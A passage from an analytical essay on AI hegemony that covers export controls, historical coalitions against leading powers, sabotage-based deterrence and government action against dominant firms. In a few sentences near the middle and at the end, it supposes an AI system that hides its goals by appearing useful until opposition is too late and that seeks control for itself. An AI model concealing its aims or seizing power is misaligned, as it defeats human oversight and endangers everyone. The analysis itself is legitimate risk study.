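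A sevenfold advantage in computing capacity has thus produced a lead of only a few months in models. One reason is copying. Another, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, is that a model's quality depends on how much capacity one project can use, and many companies share America's chips. *Why America Wins* estimates that Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced capacity, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The Chinese government could offset much of the national gap by concentrating the country's chips in one project.

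### What the figures leave out

American export controls are partly responsible for the difference in computing capacity. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think the controls will probably prevent it from catching up by 2030. Differences in spending also contribute. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone.

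Counting chips by country also understates what Chinese developers can use, because they rent capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that China would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site. Trade data also suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

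The ServerNews forecast predates a new American rule that took effect on 16 November. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule requires foreign data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify the end users, and tightens licensing for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. American AI companies are also restricting methods that Chinese developers have long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If these measures work, the gap between American and Chinese models may widen over the next year or two, since today's Chinese models were developed when renting chips was easier.

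The controls have some of the weaknesses of Britain's bans. Nvidia loses sales, as the British machine makers did, and officials disagree with one another. The treasury secretary said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce might have delayed to protect relations with Beijing. This is far from the coordinated effort that Davidson thinks a country would need. But an advanced chip is much harder to reproduce than a spinning machine. No engineer could memorise the design of a chip factory and rebuild it within two years, so even leaky controls may last longer than Britain's did.

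Unreleased models are harder to account for. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for four months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month before publishing its weights. The real gap in early November would then have been about five months, not 64 days. Outsiders rarely know how long either the leader or the follower has held a model back.

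The published gap would be most misleading if the leaders stopped releasing their newest models, as they do in Kokotajlo's scenario. Open-weight models would catch up with the last public closed models, and the gap would seem to vanish even if the real one was growing. Outsiders would then need other evidence, such as the share of a developer's computing capacity used for its own research rather than for customers.

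## When rivals join forces against the leader

Rivals that can't copy a leader quickly enough can still combine against it. Qin's neighbours and the Indian states were each strong enough to do this at some point but failed to stay united. Europe's states eventually succeeded against Napoleon, and the Allies did against Hitler. Because the record shows no general tendency towards balance, Nexon recommends studying balancing as a subject in its own right.

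A coalition needs members who fear the leader more than they fear one another. They must also trust one another, because a state that sends its army against the leader exposes its own borders to its neighbours, and any member could make a separate peace. They must then agree on who will pay. Suppose each of ten states would lose 100 if the leader won, and any six of them could prevent this by spending 30 each. The coalition would spend 180 to prevent losses of 1,000, but every state would prefer to be among the four that spend nothing. While they argue about this, the leader may become too strong for all ten to defeat together.

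### Why the early coalitions against France failed

France fought most of Europe from 1792 to 1815. Historians usually count seven coalitions against it.

| Coalition | Main members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Dutch Republic | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew, France beat Austria, and Britain made peace |
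| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | France won at Ulm and Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | France beat Prussia at Jena and Russia at Friedland |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | France beat Austria at Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | The allies won at Waterloo |

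France's neighbours saw the danger early, and most were at war with it by the spring of 1793, three years before Napoleon commanded an army. Some people in France saw it too. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes Lazare Carnot, who organised the revolutionary armies and warned after the victories of 1794 that further expansion would "prepare an interminable war".

Scholars disagree about how hard other states tried to resist France. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argue that between 1798 and 1813 these states mostly did not balance against it, but stayed out of the way or accepted French rewards. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that they fought and lost. He lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition. Seven followed defeat, invasion or occupation, and one followed a threat of invasion. The other two involved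 a quarrel over Poland and a Russian tsar's turn against Britain.

Whiteneck is mostly right, but he underrates greed and distrust. Prussia made peace with France in 1795 partly to free its army for Poland, which it was dividing with Austria and Russia. After Austerlitz, Prussia accepted Hanover from Napoleon, although it belonged to the British king. Napoleon then offered Hanover back to Britain, which helped push Prussia into war in 1806. By then Austria had made peace, and the French destroyed most of the Prussian army before the Russians could arrive. Between October 1805 and June 1807, Napoleon beat Austria, Prussia and Russia one after another.

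France's conscript army could also replace its losses and fight on a scale that its opponents' professional forces took years to match. France could move troops between fronts by land, while its enemies were scattered around the edge of the continent. Russia's army was large but far away, and the smaller states in between were reluctant to let it through. Britain controlled the sea but could not land a force big enough to face the main French army.

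### What changed by 1813

Whiteneck thinks a continental state's choice depended on how much Britain was doing. He describes this choice as a game in which France either threatens the state or offers it a reward, and the state either joins the coalition or stays out. France does better by threatening the state, whether or not it joins. The table therefore shows only the state's results under threat, where 4 is its best outcome in the whole game and 1 is its worst.

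| Britain's role | Result of staying out | Result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Britain absent | 2 | 1 |
| Britain supplies money, ships and troops | 1 | 4 |

The state joins the coalition if Britain helps, and otherwise stays out because it would probably lose. Whiteneck chose these rankings to fit his reading of the period, and they don't explain every case. British subsidies helped bring Austria into the war in 1805, and Austria lost within months. Austria lost again in 1809, even though a British army had been fighting in Portugal and Spain since 1808.

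By 1813, Napoleon had lost most of the main army he took into Russia in 1812, and a large French force was still tied down in Spain. Prussia had rebuilt its army with trained reserves and then conscription. The allies agreed to retreat whenever they met Napoleon himself and to attack his marshals instead. Bavaria, which had gained land and a royal crown from siding with him, changed sides just before he lost the battle of Leipzig.

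The states had also learned that a separate peace did not make them safe. Austria had signed four with France since 1797. Schweller quotes Napoleon saying that "only conquest can enable me to hold my position", and a ruler who believed this could offer his neighbours little reassurance. Austria tried to mediate in the summer of 1813 and joined the coalition when Napoleon would not give up enough. In March 1814 the four main allies each promised 150,000 men and agreed not to make peace separately, and Britain also promised £5 million in subsidies.

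The coalition that won was better organised, but it also benefited from Napoleon's own mistake. Rosecrance and Lo are right that the allies succeeded only after his defeat in Russia.

### The alliance against Hitler

The response to Nazi Germany was slow at first. The political scientist Robert Kaufman (not the Kaufman of the eight-case study) blames democratic politics for the delay, arguing that Hitler had given ample warning of his intentions. Stephen Walt answers that Hitler's aims were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938, and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939, when Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Schweller finds Walt's answer convincing.

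That explains Britain and France better than it explains the coalition that won, because Hitler brought in its two strongest members himself. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939, helped to divide Poland, and began fighting Germany only when Germany invaded it in June 1941. Hitler declared war on the United States that December.

### Armies alarm great powers more than navies do

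France and Germany both had armies that could march into their neighbours' capitals. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Jack Levy and William Thompson compared leading land powers like these with leading sea powers over the last five centuries. They ranked powers separately on land in Europe and at sea around the world. They measured balancing by the number and size of the alliances that great powers formed against the leader, and they also counted the alliances formed with it.

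Coalitions against a leader were frequent in Europe and much rarer in the global system. As naval power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with it more often than against it. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that great powers systematically resisted land powers that came close to hegemony, but not weaker leaders.

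The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reprints the full explanation, which is that armies threaten other states' survival while navies mainly protect trade. The leading sea power is usually also the leading economy, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century, Britain was in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States is now. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they can also gain from its markets, the order it maintains, and its help against a dangerous neighbour. In 1915 the writer Norman Angell argued that the world feared German militarism and not British sea power because sea power "does not encroach on social and political freedom".

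Many Indians would have disagreed with Angell, since leading sea powers conquered plenty of weaker countries. Levy and Thompson's claim is only about great powers, and even there it has exceptions. France and Spain joined the American colonists' war against Britain, and Britain lost. In 1800 Russia, Sweden, Denmark and Prussia formed an armed league to protect their shipping from British searches. The league planned joint convoys and a fleet of 10 to 15 large warships in the North Sea, according to CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security. But Prussia had little sea trade and joined under pressure, while Sweden wanted Norway, which belonged to Denmark. The league collapsed in 1801 after the Russian tsar's murder and a British attack on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen.

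David Blagden, a scholar of international security, objected in 2011 that Britain and the United States may seem unthreatening because water separates them from other great powers, regardless of their naval strength. The Dutch are a partial test because they led at sea but had land borders. England and France attacked them together in 1672, which fits Blagden's objection. But Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor soon came to their aid against France, and England made peace, as Levy and Thompson's theory would predict.

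Blagden also pointed out that a state can balance by arming itself without finding an ally. Germany did this when it built a battle fleet against Britain before 1914. Levy and Thompson themselves treat arming as one of the usual responses to a powerful army, so counting only alliances probably understates the resistance to sea powers.

Another difficulty for the theory is that many states allied with Britain because they feared France. Sea powers may therefore owe some of their popularity to fear of land powers. The United States after the Cold War is better evidence. It kept its allies and faced no opposing coalition of great powers, even though no land power was close to dominating Europe.

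### Would an AI leader look like a land power or a sea power?

The Industrial Revolution made trade an easier route to power than conquest, according to *By Land or by Sea* (2025), and today undersea cables carry 99% of international communications traffic. A company or country that sells AI over those cables looks much more like a sea power than like Napoleon. Its customers may dislike the price, but it isn't about to invade them. If Levy and Thompson's finding applied to AI, such a leader could attract more partners as it grew stronger. That would remove one of the main obstacles to gradual hegemony.

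However, other great powers could tolerate Britain's navy partly because it couldn't conquer them. AI has no such natural limit. The same model that keeps a foreign ministry's accounts might also find flaws in the country's military software, so a supplier could become a threat without building anything as visible as an army. According to Schweller, Walt judges a threat by a state's total power, its closeness, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. An AI supplier's intentions could seem harmless for years while the other three factors rose.

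Rivals of a leader in AI might notice the danger too late. Or they might foresee it and treat even a friendly supplier as dangerous, in which case AI would provoke more opposition than sea power did. A government in the lead would probably cause this fear sooner than a company would, because it already has armed forces that could use the technology. An AI system pursuing its own goals would threaten everyone, but it would have strong reason to appear merely useful until opposition could no longer stop it. Levy and Thompson warned in 2007 that the patterns they found probably don't generalise beyond the systems they studied, and the differences between AI and sea power are good reasons to take that warning seriously.

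### Four years or ten

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* proposes that speed decides whether an actor becomes a hegemon. The essay compares the actor's power, and how fast it grows, with how readily the others combine and how strong they would be together. The actor becomes a hegemon if it passes a self-sustaining level of power, which the essay calls "escape velocity", before the others can recognise the threat, coordinate and act.

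In its fast scenario, a company grows from about $10 billion in annual revenue in 2025 to tens of trillions in under four years. Even reaching $10 trillion would take ten doublings, or one about every five months. Over ten years, one doubling a year would be enough. Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled about every three months on average between the end of 2025 and October 2026. From August to October, however, it grew at a pace that would double it in eight or nine months, which is slower than the four-year path requires but faster than the ten-year path requires.

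The essay holds that would-be hegemons usually succeeded while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed when their expansion slowed. Its examples, Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, only partly support this claim. Napoleon benefited from speed between 1805 and 1807, but coalitions had been forming against France for over a decade. They had enough time to form but kept losing. The main coalition against Germany and Japan came together in 1941, while both countries were still expanding quickly, because Germany and Japan attacked new enemies. Rapid conquest gave rivals less time to coordinate, but it also made the danger obvious.

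The slow cases are harder for the essay to explain. Rome took centuries and Qin more than one, yet their rivals still failed to combine effectively. The outcome depended on how much time remained once the rivals agreed on who the main threat was, and Qin's neighbours recognised the threat late. Suppose a coalition needs five years to form and act after its members recognise the threat. A leader whose rise takes four years wins even if everyone recognises the threat on the first day. A leader whose rise takes ten years loses if its rivals recognise the threat in year three, but wins if they recognise it in year seven, when only three years remain.

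A ten-year transition is therefore safer than a four-year one only if people use the extra years. They may have a better chance of doing so with AI than Qin's neighbours did, since researchers publish comparisons of models every month and investors watch revenue closely. The essay recommends watching growth in companies' recurring revenue and each country's share of AI computing capacity. Neither measure would reveal a powerful model that its developer kept private.

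### Early signs in the AI industry

The essay suggests that opposition to Anthropic has already begun, citing a price war that Meta started and a coalition of the largest AI companies in support of open-weight models, which it describes as symbolically directed against Anthropic. According to the essay, Anthropic's potential opponents together are still stronger than Anthropic, but this may change before they can form an effective coalition. Among countries, the essay predicts that a fast transition would produce American hegemony, while one lasting decades would give China and middle-sized powers many chances to join forces.

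Supporting open weights is an easy way to balance against a leader. A company that publishes a model helps every other rival of the leader without having to trust any of them, so the coalition avoids the problem that divided Austria and Prussia. Members may also profit, for instance by selling the chips or cloud services that the free models run on. This makes it hard to tell opposition to a leader from ordinary business, since Meta, for example, would have a reason to cut prices even if no company were close to dominance.

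Some of Anthropic's strongest rivals also help it. Google, for example, is both an investor and a supplier. This fits well with Schweller's account of bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side. He argues that Walt and his critics wrongly treat bandwagoning as surrender to a threat, when states more often do it for gain and may face no threat at all. A company can publicly support open-weight models while taking a share of the leader's profits.

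### Deterrence without a coalition

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for states to stop a leader without forming an alliance. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it, starting with covert cyberattacks on the training run or the power supply and, if those failed, perhaps bombing the data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to dominate. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think something like it already exists.

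The plan is attractive because one capable state can carry it out without trusting others or waiting for them to contribute. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the arrangement more stable by having states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others verify what the centres are doing.

Critics doubt that states would detect a bid for dominance in time to stop it. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show that researchers inside it have discovered a much better training method. Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can store copies of a model in several places and spread its computing across many sites. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the kind of war the plan is meant to prevent, which makes the threat less believable. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of these problems, because a state retaliates after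 an unmistakable attack. Under this plan, a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence about what a rival might soon be able to do.

Defenders can answer that sabotage only has to delay a project. A delay of a few months might erase a lead of that length, and even an uncertain threat could make a government cautious. This strategy works best against a sudden bid for dominance. If progress is slow, each new model is only a little better than the last, and sabotaging any single training run may not seem worth the risk of war.

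## How governments took power back from companies

A state that fears a foreign AI project may have to choose between waiting and sabotage. It can control a company on its own territory more easily, because it makes the laws that let the company own property and enforce contracts. Governments used that power against the English East India Company, Standard Oil and the Bell System, and all three eventually lost control of their fields. This took decades each time, and the owners seldom suffered much.

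### Parliament and the East India Company

Parliament mostly left the East India Company alone while it made money. From 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year out of its new revenue from Bengal, so ministers had a financial interest in its success. In June 1772 a London banker who had bet on a fall in the Company's shares lost heavily and fled to France, and the panic that followed made credit scarce across Britain. The Company had warehouses full of unsold tea and owed the government customs duties. It could no longer borrow enough to pay its debts, so it asked the government for a loan. Parliament agreed but imposed conditions on the Company, and it added more over the next 85 years.

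| Act | What prompted it | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Near-bankruptcy | Free choice of its rulers in India, since Parliament named the first governor-general and his council | Territory, army and trade monopoly |
| 1784 | Costly wars in India and scandals over officials' fortunes | The last word on policy, which went to a government Board of Control | Trade, and the right to appoint most officials |
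| 1813 | Expiry of its charter, and pressure from merchants outside London | Its monopoly on trade with India | Its monopoly on tea and trade with China |
| 1833 | Expiry of its charter again, and demands to open the China trade | All its trade | The government of India, and a 10.5% dividend from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | The Indian rebellion of 1857 | Territory, army and administration | The dividend, until 1874 |

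For most of this time, the acts gave London more control over the Company without reducing the Company's power in India. The Company conquered most of the subcontinent between 1773 and 1858, under closer supervision at each stage.

The Company also fought back in Parliament. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed handing its government of India to seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Commons passed his bill, but the Company campaigned against it, and George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, the king dismissed the government, and Parliament passed William Pitt's milder act in 1784.

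Parliament's most useful tool against the East India Company was the expiry date on the Company's charter. From 1793 Parliament renewed the charter for twenty years at a time, so opponents only had to persuade it to renew on terms less favorable to the Company, rather than prove in court that the Company had broken a law. Merchants in Liverpool and Glasgow knew years in advance when the charter would next expire, and they prepared petitions for the renewal.

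The last step was quick by comparison. The rebellion began among the Company's soldiers in May 1857. Fifteen months later, Parliament passed the act transferring India to the Crown. The Crown took over in November 1858, 93 years after the Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company's shareholders kept receiving dividends for another sixteen years.

### Standard Oil and the Bell System

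Standard Oil gained control of American oil refining around 1880, ten years before Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal law against monopolies. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the Standard Oil trust, but the owners reorganised in New Jersey, where the law let one company hold shares in others. In 1895 the US Supreme Court sided with a trust that refined nearly all American sugar, ruling that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. That left the Sherman Act of little use against refiners until 1904, when the court upheld the break-up of a railway holding company.

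Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil had already made the company notorious when a federal investigation reported in May 1906 that it was still getting secret railway rates. The government sued that November. The Supreme Court ordered the company broken up in May 1911, and it split into 34 companies that December. John D. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received a proportional stake in each. The shares soon rose sharply, and many of the new companies kept to their old territories for years.

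Bell lost less at first. In January 1949 the government sued to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. Under a settlement in January 1956, Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of unregulated businesses such as computers, and it had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly for free. Electronics companies could now use Bell's transistor patents, but they still couldn't offer a rival telephone service because Bell controlled the network.

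Complaints from competitors such as MCI helped bring about the next suit, in November 1974. Bell's parent company, AT&T, agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of its laboratories, and gained the right to sell computers. In 2005 one of the regional companies it had given up bought AT&T and took its name.

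The Defense Department took Bell's side in both antitrust cases. Bell managed a nuclear weapons laboratory and built air-defence systems, and in the early 1950s defence officials asked the Justice Department to postpone the first case. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the government to drop the second, arguing that national security required a unified network. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, continued the case anyway.

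### Google and Meta in court

The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had kept the monopoly illegally, largely by paying to be the default search engine. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025, partly because AI assistants had begun to compete with search. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for Google's Gemini assistant, and ordered the company to share some of its search data with rivals. Google can still pay to be the default. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's click rate by little more than one percentage point, so the sharing may not change much.

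Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government and its allies asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the suit warn that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it won its users by competing fairly. Both sides have asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

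Google avoided a break-up in its advertising case too. The government sued in 2023 and won a ruling in 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly in the technology that places ads on websites. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered changes to the system but let Google keep all of it. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her opinion that a forced sale was "neither realistic nor needed".

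ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Google told the court its advertising exchange handles 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working". It also reports the Justice Department's warning that if Google kept the technology, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. Both arguments would be stronger for a company whose AI ran much of the economy, because breaking up the company would be more disruptive and supervising it would be harder.

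Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found that Google had broken the law but let it keep the means it had used to do so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. Investors also seem to think the penalties were light. By early September, Alphabet's shares had risen 45% since Judge Mehta's decision, though enthusiasm for AI explains part of that.

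The government lost its case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta was currently a monopoly, whether or not it had been one before. He found that the FTC had failed to prove this because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

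| Case | Suit | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court ordered dissolution, May 1911 | 4½ years |
| Bell, patents | January 1949 | Settlement, January 1956 | 7 years |
| Bell, local telephone companies | November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 9 years |
| Google, search | October 2020 | Judge refused a break-up, September 2025 | Almost 5 years, before appeals |
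| Meta | December 2020 | Government lost, November 2025 | Almost 5 years, before appeals |
| Google, advertising | January 2023 | Judge refused a break-up, September 2026 | Over 3½ years, before appeals |

In a four-year takeoff, only the advertising case would have been decided in time, even if the government had filed every case on the first day. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for a case as fast as Standard Oil's if the government sued within about five and a half years. But governments have usually waited much longer. Standard had dominated refining for about 26 years before the federal suit, and Google had dominated search for about ten.

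A suit also needs a monopolist, so if three or four AI developers stay roughly level, as they have in 2026, the government may have no case against any of them until one pulls ahead. By then the takeoff could be well advanced. And if the market changes as quickly as social media did, a judge may find that the monopoly alleged in the complaint no longer exists, even if the company is more powerful than before.

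### When governments don't act

Governments acted in response to events such as a bankruptcy, a rebellion, a journalist's exposé and complaints from competitors. A company that grew smoothly, paid its taxes and kept its customers happy might give a government no such reason to act. Some companies also have friends in government who can block action.

In *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms* (2025), Mara Faccio and John McConnell studied how much such friends help. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who argued that new firms continually destroy old ones. They listed the 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries in about 1910, ranked by the book value of the owners' stake, and checked which were still in their country's top 20 in 2018. Only 13.6% were. From 2000 to 2018, 43.8% kept their place in the top 20.

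In *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?*, a summary of their own study, Faccio and McConnell report that politically connected firms were more than twice as likely as others to stay in the top 20 between 2000 and 2018. They counted a firm as connected if a top officer, director or large shareholder was a member of parliament or a government minister. Better management doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the connected firms were no more profitable or productive. Patents and research spending helped firms stay on top over those 18 years, but less than connections did, and innovation made surprisingly little difference over the century.

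Connections helped mainly in countries that restricted both foreign trade and cross-border capital flows. Restricting only one was not enough. A minister can protect a weak company from domestic competitors, but if foreign firms can sell in the country and investors can fund new competitors, the company will probably still lose its market position.

Italy offers a partial test of whether political connections helped large firms stay on top. In 1911 about a quarter of its largest firms had such connections. When the fascist regime collapsed in 1943 and 1944, new laws cut business ties to it, and firms that lost their connections became much more likely to drop out of the ranks of the largest. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but Italy was also a battlefield in those years, and the war may have hurt firms close to the regime in other ways.

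According to the published abstract, political connections combined with rules limiting entry "can play a role" in keeping large firms large. Faccio and McConnell's 2020 draft had called the role "formidable". The weaker wording is sensible, because the draft had data on political connections in 1910 for only 19 of the 60 countries. A firm can also be among the largest in its country without dominating any market.

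The older cases fit the pattern fairly well. The East India Company had many shareholders in Parliament and a legal monopoly that shut out other English traders. Regulators kept out Bell's competitors. Standard Oil had political allies too, but no law stopped anyone from drilling in Texas, and the company was losing market share well before the government broke it up.

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to combine influence with rules in this way. He says Dario Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and that new models would wait in long queues for its approval while Anthropic complied easily. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but a restaurant costs far less to open than an AI laboratory, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Faccio and McConnell's results suggest watching for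 rules that keep out foreign competitors. As long as American companies can build on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor has done, a licensing office would probably not be enough to protect the leading American developers. Combining one with a ban on foreign models and investment would be more worrying.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government moved much faster against Anthropic in 2026 than it ever had against Google. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which conflicted with Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, gives the dates. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth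 formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The courts took about six months to reach full decisions, and they disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had acted illegally out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026). She had already blocked some of the measures temporarily. Her final order struck down President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. But the Pentagon can still choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

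Hegseth had also used a second law, passed in 2018 to protect government supply chains, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 in his favour (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously his argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risk of a shutdown against other risks.

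On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon could limit Anthropic's role in the military within days. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its annualised revenue still grew ninefold in the ten months to October 2026.

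In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude and was not trying to make the company less dominant. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The Defense Department could drop Anthropic because it had alternatives, whereas it had protected Bell because it depended on the company. Even so, it allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude. If one developer's models become much better than the rest, or if officials build years of work around them, the department may defend that developer as it once defended Bell.

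Governments may also struggle to inspect the AI models they depend on. In the case before Lin, the Justice Department's lawyers argued that these models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military can't evaluate them as it would hardware. They argued this to justify excluding Claude, but it is true of every supplier's models, including OpenAI's.

### A suit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said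 that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

This is a private suit, and public statements in favour of slowing down are not necessarily an agreement to do it. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because cartels do that to raise prices, and a joint slowdown could look similar even if its purpose were to give governments time to respond. If it froze everyone's position or kept new developers out, it could also help the leader, as the railways' agreement to share out oil traffic helped Standard. A government that set the pace itself would avoid the antitrust problem and could apply the same limits to companies that had not volunteered.

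### Powers faster than a lawsuit

In June 2026 the US government went much further than dropping a supplier when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the models on a Tuesday and took both offline by the end of that week to comply with the order, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

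Governments have several other powers that work in days or months.

| Power | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Offline within four days of release |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Claude, February and March 2026 | 10 days from ultimatum to removal order |
| Wartime control | Bell's telephones, 1918 | 16 days from Congress's approval to takeover |
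| Seizure by presidential order | American steel mills, 1952 | Hours, but the Supreme Court reversed it after 55 days |
| Fine by a regulator | Alibaba in China, 2020–21 | 107 days from the start of the investigation |

The American government took over the telephone network in August 1918 and gave it back a year later. It left Bell's managers in charge, because nobody else knew how to run the system, and it approved higher rates. Similarly, a government could seize an AI company's offices and data centres within a day, but it would still need the company's engineers, and perhaps its AI systems, to operate them.

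The steel seizure failed for a different reason. President Truman took the mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. So courts can also act quickly, at least when stopping a government. China's leaders face fewer such limits. In November 2020, regulators there halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

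Most countries have no comparable power over the leading developers. The June restriction cut off British users along with everyone else, and Kahn cites a report that Britain's government is studying what losing access to the best models would cost. The government plans to spend £1.1 billion on AI hardware and £500 million on a fund for domestic AI. It can regulate Anthropic's sales in Britain, but banning Claude would also hurt any British businesses that depend on it.

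Fast powers, such as seizing a company or threatening to shut it down until it obeys, give control to whoever runs the government. The antitrust case against Standard Oil instead divided control among 34 companies, at least on paper. Fast powers may remove the danger of a company becoming a hegemon, but they increase the danger of a state becoming one, and no higher authority can sue a state or revoke its charter.

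Orders like these would work against an AI system pursuing its own goals only while the people who received them could still carry them out. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline because it controlled the computers the model ran on. Governments have also made it easier for owners to give up power by letting them keep much of their money, as Parliament did with the East India Company's dividend. That would not help with an AI system that sought control for its own sake.

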